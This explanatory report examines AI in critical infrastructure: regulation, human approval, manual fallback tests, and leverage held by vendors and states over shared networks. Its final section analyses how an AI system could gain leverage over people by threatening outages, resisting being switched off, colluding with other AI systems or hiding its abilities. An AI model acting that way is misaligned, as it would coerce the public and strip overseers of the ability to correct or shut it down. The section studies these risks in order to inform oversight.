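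In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need it, test and govern it, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They also want people, not language models, to make safety decisions.

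Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is binding but requires little. Most of the law limits the government's power to restrict private computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. The company deploying the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the American standards agency. The company can write the policy after it starts using the system, and the section does not require a test of manual operation.

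As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities on 17 September 2026 to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due in 60 days, or about mid-November. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, describes the order as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. The known uses are fairly modest; King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

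Utilities in New York have to state what kind of model each AI system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). This is useful because most figures on AI adoption combine the two. But a list of models does not show which ones a utility could do without. The commission could learn much more by also asking how long the utility could maintain service without each system and when staff last tried to do so.

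### When waiting for approval makes things worse

Requiring human approval for every action would make some infrastructure more dangerous. Grid failures can happen faster than people can react, as the one in Spain did, so a law that made automatic relays wait for a person's approval would cause blackouts.

For slower decisions, whether requiring human approval helps depends on how often the system is wrong and how long people have to check. Suppose an AI controller deals with 1,000 overloaded lines a year and chooses the wrong action for 2% of them. If an engineer must approve every action and catches 80% of the mistakes, the rule prevents 16 bad outcomes a year. But each check takes a minute, and in 5% of cases the line trips before then, so the rule also causes about 50.

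If a wrong action by the system and a tripped line are equally bad, approval is worthwhile only when the system is wrong more than 6.25% of the time (50 ÷ (1,000 × 0.8)). If the lines could all wait ten minutes, approval would prevent the same 16 bad outcomes and take about 17 hours of an engineer's time a year. The 80% figure is probably too high for someone who approves actions all day. But a wrong action could be much worse than one tripped line, which would strengthen the case for approval.

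In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for bounded autonomy, with different modes of human oversight for different infrastructure sectors. The mode depends on the task's complexity and risk, and on how severe the consequences would be. They also point out that AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures outside their training assumptions. Such a crisis leaves people very little time to check the AI when they have the most reason to distrust it.

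This is a good argument against a uniform approval rule but a weak one against human oversight in general. People can set the controller's limits in advance, as they already do for relays, and still require human approval for decisions that are slow or hard to reverse. Article 14 would allow this. Fast systems also need a tested fallback more than slow ones, because staff will have no time to work one out.

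### Which rules require proof that manual operation works

None of the rules above requires a company to show that it could maintain normal service manually after losing an AI system. The nearest requirements concern restarting a grid after a blackout. NERC's standard EOP-005 requires tests of each black-start station at least every three years. Grid operators must also verify their restoration plans every five years, but may use a simulation. EU electricity rules require a similar test of black-start stations every three years.

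These tests prove that certain machines will start without outside power, but not that staff could restore the whole grid, as Spain's regulator found after the 2025 blackout. They also do not prove that staff could schedule power stations for a week without their usual software. None of these laws includes a comparable test for ports, warehouses or farms.

A duty that exists only on paper can also fail in the emergency it was written for. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* says that governance principles assume institutions have reliable infrastructure and can keep enforcing the principles, but that these conditions are often the first to break down under stress. A plan to call in twenty retired engineers is of little use if the telephone network is down, and staff would discover that problem only by trying the plan.

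The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), an American project for small operators of essential services, suggests a drill called a "Day Without Internet", in which staff would run the service manually for a day with the connection cut. The project focuses on cyberattacks made worse by AI, but the drill would also reveal any AI system that stops working without its vendor's cloud. It would not reveal dependence on a model that runs on site. A regulator could cover both kinds of system by requiring the company to switch off the models as well as the connection.

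A regulator could ask a national grid control room to spend a few hours in a simulator with the AI tools disabled, then run a short live test on part of the grid. A full day without the usual software would be too risky. The rule would need a measurable target, such as meeting 90% of normal demand for four hours. Otherwise a company could pass by reading its emergency plan aloud to staff.

### How long the cheap remedies will last

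Regulators may not have long to introduce such tests cheaply. Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2026, expect AI to gradually displace human workers in infrastructure. As people came to rely on AI more, they would have fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. AI also needs the power, water and communications networks it helps run, so a failure in either could spread to the other.

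Pendleton and colleagues recommend that companies and American federal and state governments apply established ways of managing risky new technology to AI in infrastructure. The recommendations are urgent because, they argue, fixing problems or going back could be difficult and prohibitively expensive once AI is built into these systems. For now, AI has enough money and momentum behind it that the industry can afford to make it resilient.

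They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The comparison is fair for equipment that lasts decades, such as a crane built without a cab or an inverter that needs new hardware to be secure. It is weaker for software, because a company may replace an AI model every year or two, and a regulator could attach new conditions each time.

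Waiting also has an advantage, because regulators do not yet know which jobs AI will take over and could spend money protecting the wrong ones. But staff will leave and old systems will be retired before regulators find out. NESO, for example, could be required by a rule passed in 2027 to keep a working copy of the balancing systems it plans to retire in 2028. If the rule were passed in 2030, it could only require NESO to build new ones.

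## How control of a shared network becomes political leverage

How long a company can manage without an AI system affects how much the system's supplier, or a government the supplier has to obey, can demand for keeping it running. The theory behind this is older than AI-run infrastructure and comes mostly from studies of personal relationships, wartime trade and bank transfers.

### Power as the other side's dependence

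Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treats power as a property of a relationship, not of a person or organisation. B depends on A more when B badly wants something that A controls, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. A's power follows directly from this:

**power of A over B = dependence of B on A**

A usually needs something from B too, so the same holds in the other direction. If they are equally dependent, neither has an advantage, but each can still put a lot of pressure on the other.

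Emerson gives no units, but a simple case can use money. Suppose an AI vendor earns a profit of £1 million a month from a grid company under a contract with five years left. If the vendor permanently withdraws its scheduling software, the grid company loses £10 million a month until it has a replacement.

| | Grid company loses | Vendor loses |
|---|---|---|
| First month | £10 million | £1 million |
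| In total, if a replacement takes six months | £60 million | £60 million |
| In total, if a replacement takes one month | £10 million | £60 million |

With a six-month replacement the totals are equal, but the grid company has to find its money ten times as fast, and may give in before the vendor feels much. With a tested fallback that is ready in a month, the vendor has far more to lose. (A vendor that could quickly find another customer would lose less than the table shows.)

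The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a country gains influence from trade because it could stop trading, and that it has the most influence over partners that would suffer most and longest from the interruption. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only about 1% of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but Germany could do without it much more easily than Bulgaria could.

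Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country stockpiles imported materials and trades with reliable partners so that other countries have less influence over it. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees this effect in today's stockpiles of rare earths and efforts to make more semiconductors at home.

### Hubs that let states watch others or cut them off

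Hirschman's examples involve two countries at a time. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks, which tend to concentrate around a few hubs because newcomers join where others already are. A state can use a hub to read the information passing through it (the "panopticon effect") or to deny others access (the "chokepoint effect").

A state can use a shared network as political leverage only if the network runs through one or a few hubs, the state has physical or legal authority over those hubs, and it has laws and agencies capable of using that authority. If two states share authority over a hub, they may have to agree before using it this way.

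The main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it. Banks had founded SWIFT in the 1970s partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank, but SWIFT became an even bigger hub. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, which was easier because SWIFT kept a copy of them in Virginia. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

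The internet turned out differently. The United States had the hubs on its territory, and its intelligence agencies collected huge amounts of data from traffic passing through American companies. But Farrell and Newman found that the government lacked the legal means to make those companies cut other countries off. The government also thought an open internet was good for American business.

Farrell and Newman write about states. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines the idea more broadly, as an "actor" using its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A company could fit that definition too.

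### Whether AI-run infrastructure meets the conditions

The answer differs for the companies that supply models, the cloud companies that run them, and the makers of the equipment they control. These are judgements:

| | Few hubs? | Under which state's authority? | Can that state use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | For the most capable general models, but not for small forecasting models | Mostly the United States | Partly, through sanctions |
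| Cloud hosts | Yes | The United States, though the EU has authority over their European business | Yes, through sanctions and orders to hand over data |
| Equipment makers | For some products | Often China | Probably |

Model providers fit this pattern least well for now. The learned models that grids depend on most are small forecasting tools, which an operator can run itself, as ERCOT does with its battery forecasts. A company can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no provider can withdraw it. American rules on the most capable models have been unstable. In January 2025 the government issued controls on exporting their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), then announced in May that it would scrap the controls.

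A grid company can also change its model without waiting for other companies to do the same. A bank that left SWIFT on its own would lose contact with thousands of other banks, so the banks would all have to move together. But a utility in Ohio gains nothing from using the same forecasting model as a utility in Kent. The lock-in that Farrell and Newman describe is therefore weaker for AI models than for bank messages. A utility can still get stuck with one provider, but mostly for the reasons given earlier, such as retired software and staff who have left.

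Farrell and Newman identified cloud companies as hubs in 2019. Three American firms (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) now have more than 60% of the world cloud market. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can require such firms to hand over data they hold abroad. Disclosure of a power grid's data could matter as much as a shutdown, because an attacker could use the grid's fault records and network model to work out which lines to cut to black out a city. However, many control systems still run on site, and NESO's new balancing platform is spread over several data centres.

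Equipment makers can dominate a market without controlling a hub. The Chinese state-owned company ZPMC made about 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes in American ports, but a port can keep using the cranes it owns if relations with China break down. Leverage depends on whether the manufacturer keeps a link to the machine after selling it, as many inverter makers do. Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence agencies, so the government probably has the authority to order a manufacturer to use that link. Nobody outside China knows how readily a manufacturer would comply with an order that could ruin its export business.

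### Digital services that companies withdrew

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required an American company to cut off an Indian one, and that it had paid for its licences. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July.

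The EU had no authority over Nayara in India, but it did have authority over Microsoft's business in Europe, and that was apparently enough for Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. The suspension achieved little, because Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, within days. Nayara did cut its refinery's output, but mainly because shipowners and buyers were avoiding its fuel.

The fear of losing a service has sometimes had more effect than the loss itself. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Still, by the end of October the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

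Model providers have cut off customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, after reports that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. It bought some access to Claude through other hosts and steered its users towards a Google model. The change inconvenienced programmers but was not dangerous. Five days would be far too short for a grid operator that had to test a new model before letting it schedule power stations.

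### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the largest dispute so far between a state and an AI vendor, it was the customer that cut off the vendor. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions.

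Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, drawing on the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) report in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*. Hegseth then formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

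The difference between "immediately" and 180 days suggests that some military users could not switch at once. The 180 days are therefore a rough upper limit on how long the Pentagon thought replacing Anthropic would take. The Pentagon had also signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, so it had alternatives. In Emerson's terms, its dependence on Anthropic was real but modest.

Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found one of them illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot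 Mutiny.

The ruling could also affect vendors that have never threatened anyone. Anthropic makes this objection in its petition for a rehearing by the full court, warning of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, also complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk. CCIA has an obvious interest, but its complaint and the security concern can both be right. A customer should worry about a vendor's remote control, but a government that could blacklist vendors without evidence of hostility could punish almost any of them.

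The petition was filed on 13 October, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon lost the model without getting the contract term it wanted. Both had some leverage, but they either overestimated what it would get them or cared more about the principle than about the loss.

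### Why chokepoints lose their power

Using a chokepoint encourages others to build a way round it. Emerson expected this because an unequal relationship tempts the stronger side to use its power, which pushes the weaker side to want less, find alternatives or band together with others in the same position. He also described a less healthy response, in which the weaker side gets used to the demands. For example, a utility might rewrite its policies to suit its vendor, which makes the relationship more comfortable but leaves the utility just as dependent.

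Decades after his book on trade, Hirschman argued in *Beyond asymmetry* that he had neglected how strongly a dependent country wants to escape. The trade that dominates a small country's economy is a minor matter to the large one, so the small country gives it far more attention.

The Baltic power grid is a good example. Until February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania shared an alternating-current grid with Russia and Belarus, and a control centre in Moscow managed its frequency. Russia never cut them off, but in 2018 they agreed with the EU to leave. They spent about €1.6 billion, much of it from the EU, on new lines, synchronous condensers and other equipment, and joined the continental European grid on 9 February 2025, nearly seven years after the agreement.

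Threats also have to be credible. A vendor that shut down one country's grid software would frighten customers elsewhere. If it has 100 equally profitable customers and 20 of the others leave, the shutdown costs it 21 times what it earned from the target. A government that orders the shutdown does not bear that cost directly, which makes its threat more believable than the vendor's. The target must also believe that giving in will end the pressure, or it has no reason to give in.

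A vendor that has already used its position to raise prices may have little leverage left for political demands. Suppose a utility would pay at most £30 million a year to keep a service. If the vendor already charges £30 million, it can't also get the utility to lobby for a law unless it lowers the price. Governments are more likely than companies to give up revenue for political influence.

Targets can retaliate too. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and magnets. In late May the United States restricted sales to China of software for designing chips. By early July the Americans had lifted the software restrictions as part of a deal in which China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports. China announced much broader controls that October, and one in three members of the EU's chamber of commerce in China then said they were looking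 to move their sourcing elsewhere, according to The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026). (Looking is cheap, and the survey does not show how many moved.)

Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that American pressure would push rivals, and eventually allies, to build their own networks. Their Foreign Affairs essay *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) argues that the United States now faces the kind of coercion it used to practise on others. China has built the export-licensing system it needed to exploit its hold on rare earths. Europe also controls important technologies but is slow to use them as leverage, and Washington has been weakening the agencies that American economic power relied on. The institutional condition has thus become the most changeable of the three, because a state can set up a licensing office in a few years, much faster than a rival can usually replace a mine or a cloud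 industry.

### Lasting leverage and single disruptions

A cut-off gives lasting leverage only if the party that ordered it can reverse it. Iran had a reason to negotiate over SWIFT because its banks could be reconnected. If a hostile update permanently damaged millions of inverters, the attacker could not switch them back on and would have nothing to offer in a negotiation. Threatening such an attack could still win concessions, but probably only once, because the target would start replacing the equipment as soon as it took the threat seriously.

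The leverage lasts until the target can switch to an alternative. Nayara replaced its email within days, the Pentagon allowed half a year to remove Claude, and the Baltic states needed almost seven years to change grids. By comparison, a model provider serving today's grids has leverage for weeks or months, and less if the operator has kept its older software. That leverage would last years if operators had closed the spare power stations and lost the staff that the older methods require.

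Cloud hosts come closest to giving a state lasting leverage. Moving a control platform to another host is slow, the current host can stop and restart the service at will, and the American government has the legal means to order it to do so. Even so, the government could probably use this power against an ally only once or twice, because the ally would start moving to another provider. The International Criminal Court began planning such a move over one disputed email account.

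## Whether AI systems could hold that leverage over people

So far, the parties with leverage have been companies and governments that could order a service to stop. An AI system that ran the service might gain the same leverage in two ways. It could threaten to withhold or damage the service unless people gave it something. Or people could come to depend on it so heavily that they would never seriously consider switching it off, which requires much less of the AI because it would keep its position without threatening anyone.

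### When switching off costs too much

Suppose officials suspect that the AI system scheduling a country's power stations has a fault that could cause £20 billion of damage. Switching it off would remove the danger, but the country would pay more for electricity until engineers restored the older method.

| | Older method kept ready | Older method abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore it | 30 days | 200 days |
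| Extra cost per day | £10 million | £30 million |
| Total cost of switching off | £300 million | £6 billion |
| Chance of damage that would justify the cost | 1.5% | 30% |

If the officials put the chance of damage at 10%, they should switch the system off in the first case and leave it running in the second. In practice they would probably wait even longer, because the harm from switching it off is certain and immediate, while the damage from leaving it on may never happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

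In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a whole society could end up in this position. AI systems become very good at improving what people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and less good at achieving what people want, which is less crime. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is heading, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

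In Christiano's other scenario, which ends "with a bang", some AI systems learn in training to seek influence, and they behave well because useful systems get more of it. Their incentives change once people could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then set off such a failure, and the systems would have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano doubts that people could withstand it without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on machines. If people fixed every small failure promptly, they might never get a warning serious enough to prompt that effort. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

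*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. When AI does the work better, the institutions have less reason to serve people. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits can more easily ignore its citizens. Competition pushes companies and states to replace people, because those that resist fall behind.

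Dockworkers replaced by driverless vehicles would lose their leverage in much the same way, even though no AI system had tried to take it.

### Who would end up with the power

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly accept that many people could lose influence, but they expect other people to gain it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of Alignment Forum notes, points out that income from AI would go to its owners, and that governments could tax any income the AI systems kept. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and those leaders would be few enough to coordinate. The notes put the chance that everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But they end with a version of the disempowerment argument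 that their author found more convincing than expected, in which customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and stop wanting to hear warnings.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI systems would ever act together against people. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he says that AIs in China and America already seem unlikely to collude much, and he expects "checks and balances forever". The newsletter essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* replies that the argument does not need collusion. People will let AI systems act on their own because those who insist on approving each step will lose to those who don't. The one-click approvals in Britain's grid control room offer some support for this reply.

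In the online discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, one commenter listed three features of today's world that make the scenario less likely. A co-author replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the three failed completely, and expected trouble to start with AI rights. The commenter still could not see how shareholders would lose their money, and asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible and AI systems end up with power instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

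Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, instead criticizes gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out resistance and conflict, which have redirected earlier technologies. There has already been some resistance in infrastructure. Lithuania restricted manufacturers' access to solar plants, and dockworkers closed 36 American ports.

For infrastructure, the critics seem right that owners would gain the most power at first. But an owner who can give an AI system orders may still depend on it too much to remove it. That owner would have great power over customers as long as the system followed orders, but very little protection if it stopped.

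### What a threat would require

To bargain by threatening a service, an AI system would need:

- goals of its own that a concession would serve
- control over withdrawal, meaning that it could stop the service, prevent people from restoring it, and start it again once they gave in
- coordination with any other AI systems that could provide the service instead
- the ability to outlast people while the service was down

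Some general-purpose models already act as if they had goals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems pursued goals that their developers had not intended. The small forecasting models that grids use do not plan this way. An AI would also need fairly ambitious goals for bargaining over a power grid to be worthwhile. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) contrasts a system that gives advice on one stock trade within the next minute with one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no time limit. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals, and guesses that they will not seek power insatiably.

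AI systems are much further from controlling whether a service is withdrawn. A grid company can disconnect a misbehaving scheduler and use an older program, or reload an earlier version of the same model. An AI that made a threat would also reveal which system to remove. It would therefore need access to the equipment and some way to keep staff out. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 managed some of this, but crews still closed the breakers by hand. Machines without manual controls, such as rooftop inverters, would be harder for staff to take back.

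How easily AI systems could coordinate depends on how similar they are. Suppose ten systems each schedule a tenth of a country's power stations, and each has a 50% chance of joining a shutdown. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is about 0.1%. If they are copies of one model in the same situation, the chance could be close to 50%, even if they never communicate. Cowen's argument is therefore convincing for rival systems in China and America, but much less so for the systems of a hundred utilities that rent the same model.

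Different systems could also learn to act together without anyone intending it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical scenarios for a smart grid in which AI agents that trade electricity begin to collude tacitly or develop their own ways of communicating. However, colluding to raise prices is much easier than sustaining a shutdown while people offer each system a reward for returning to work.

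### Cutting off people without cutting off the AI

An AI system that wrecked the grid would lose its own electricity, which is a strong objection to the idea that it could gain anything by blacking out a whole country for weeks. The objection is weaker against a limited threat, because a system running in one region could stop scheduling power for another, or stop the warehouses and leave the grid running. Any copies of the model running on other continents would also survive a European blackout.

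The AI could also keep the outage short. Suppose its data centre has backup fuel for two days, while a city's water supply lasts one day without power. A 36-hour outage would seriously harm the city without harming the AI. The AI gains from an outage only if it outlasts people's buffer time and ends before the AI's own buffer runs out.

In this example the AI has only one day to gain anything, and after the second day someone has to deliver more diesel. Short outages are also the easiest for people to survive, and each one gives them more reason to disconnect the system before the next. Selective outages can also spread. A voltage problem in southern Spain brought down the grids of two countries in under half a minute.

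A model has an advantage over people because its files remain on disk when it loses power, so it can be restarted a month later. But someone has to restart it, and people would have good reason to refuse if it had just blackmailed them. Bales adds that people could retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among the others. An AI system could do better by trading with people than by risking such a fight.

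To outlast people for years, AI systems would need robots that could replace human workers throughout the supply chain for computing. According to Mohseni, AI would stop depending on people once it could do all human work and robots could run that supply chain without them. Today's robots are far from this. Amazon still has more human workers than robots, people operate the quay cranes at Shanghai's Yangshan terminal by remote control, and farmers drive nearly all tractors.

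These robots have taken over lifting and carrying in places designed for them, but they do not replace failed transformers or build chip factories. AI's need for human programmers has fallen much faster than its need for electricians, as Claude's 180 million lines of proofs suggest. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad making a similar distinction. In early 2025 he thought people could irrecoverably lose control within one to five years, but that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult. In the years between, AI systems would still depend on people who could no longer direct them.

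### A bargaining example

Dependence can change the terms of a deal, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose cooperation between people and an AI system is worth 100 in total. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. If they agree, each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus, which is 100 minus the two fallbacks.

| | People's fallback | AI's fallback | Surplus | People get | AI gets |
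|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can still use older systems | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| People have lost most of those systems | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
| The AI can also manage largely without people | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In general, **people's share = (100 + people's fallback − AI's fallback) ÷ 2**. If the AI's fallback is zero, people receive at least 50, even if theirs is zero too. Human dependence alone can therefore give the AI at most an equal share. To get more than half, the AI must depend less on people than they depend on it, as Emerson's theory would predict.

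The second row of the table should still worry people. If they had 60 before they adopted AI, they now get 55 from an arrangement that produces 100. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two sides met. Mohseni builds a fuller bargaining model around this point.

The result also depends on several simplifications:

- **Zero is the worst outcome.** This is reasonable if the AI only withholds a service. If it can also do damage, people's fallback could fall to −20. With an AI fallback of zero, they would then get 40 and the AI 60.
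- **The two sides bargain equally well.** If the AI could win 80% of the surplus instead of half, people in the second row would get 10 + 18 = 28, and the AI would get 72 despite needing people more than they needed it.
- **Both sides can wait equally long.** A city without water has to settle sooner than a model stored on a disk.
- **There is only one AI party.** If two AI systems could do the same job, people could turn down one and deal with the other. Their fallback would then be close to 100, and they could keep nearly everything.

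Competition among suppliers can also weaken people's leverage. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its fallback, however badly the AI needs the input. An AI system that needed electricity, for example, could buy it from whichever country demanded the least. People would have to act together to avoid this. Otherwise, whoever controlled a scarce input, such as advanced chips, would have most of the leverage.

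Mohseni's model also gives a condition under which people can be better off than before AI. Suppose they need 30% of all resources to live as well as they used to. An AI that doesn't care about them will leave them, at most, the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. If it would lose 40%, a deal that makes people better off is possible. If it would lose only 20%, no such deal is possible unless people can also harm the AI. If they could destroy another 15% of its output, their combined leverage of 35% could be enough, though the AI would then be yielding to a threat.

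The first part of this condition does not include the AI's capability. A much more capable system would be no freer of people if it still needed them just as much. Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but does not prove it, and slow progress in robotics suggests that AI's capability could grow much faster than its need for people falls.

### Why people might keep the upper hand

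The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, thinks people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. He argues that the supply of AI is limited, so it makes sense to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Smith accepts an exception if people can turn energy into more computing power, because it could then be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. Mohseni replies that people's work must also be worth more than the resources they need to live as well as before.

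Matthew Barnett, another writer Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Bales argues that an AI too weak to seize power is no threat, and one strong enough to do so may have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human anger. Only systems between those extremes would endanger people, and Bales allows that there may be none. Mohseni agrees that people could keep what they had if the AI wanted nothing of theirs. But people use land, energy and materials, and an AI with open-ended goals could outbid them for all three without attacking anyone.

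Law might protect people even after they had lost their economic value, as it now protects pensioners who own shares. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people could live on what they own if all parties accepted the same law. Mohseni objects that someone has to enforce that law. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how people might keep control of the things they care about without controlling AI directly. For example, a town that can run its own water pumps has less need to control the AI that schedules the national grid.

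The best reason to expect people to stay more powerful than AI systems is probably that they are more powerful now and can act before that changes. In Mohseni's model, people who expect a worse deal later will stop developing more independent AI, even when both sides would gain from continuing, unless the AI can make a promise that will still bind it when it is stronger. This gives a capable AI a reason to hide its abilities, even if it means no harm. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a simpler game and finds that if an AI would do at least as well by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, the only equilibrium is for people to strike first and the AI to fight.

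In both models, people can choose to stop the AI. The power-station example shows how that choice could become unaffordable. Stopping the scheduler would cost officials £300 million at first, but £6 billion once engineers had abandoned the older method, even if the AI had become no more capable.
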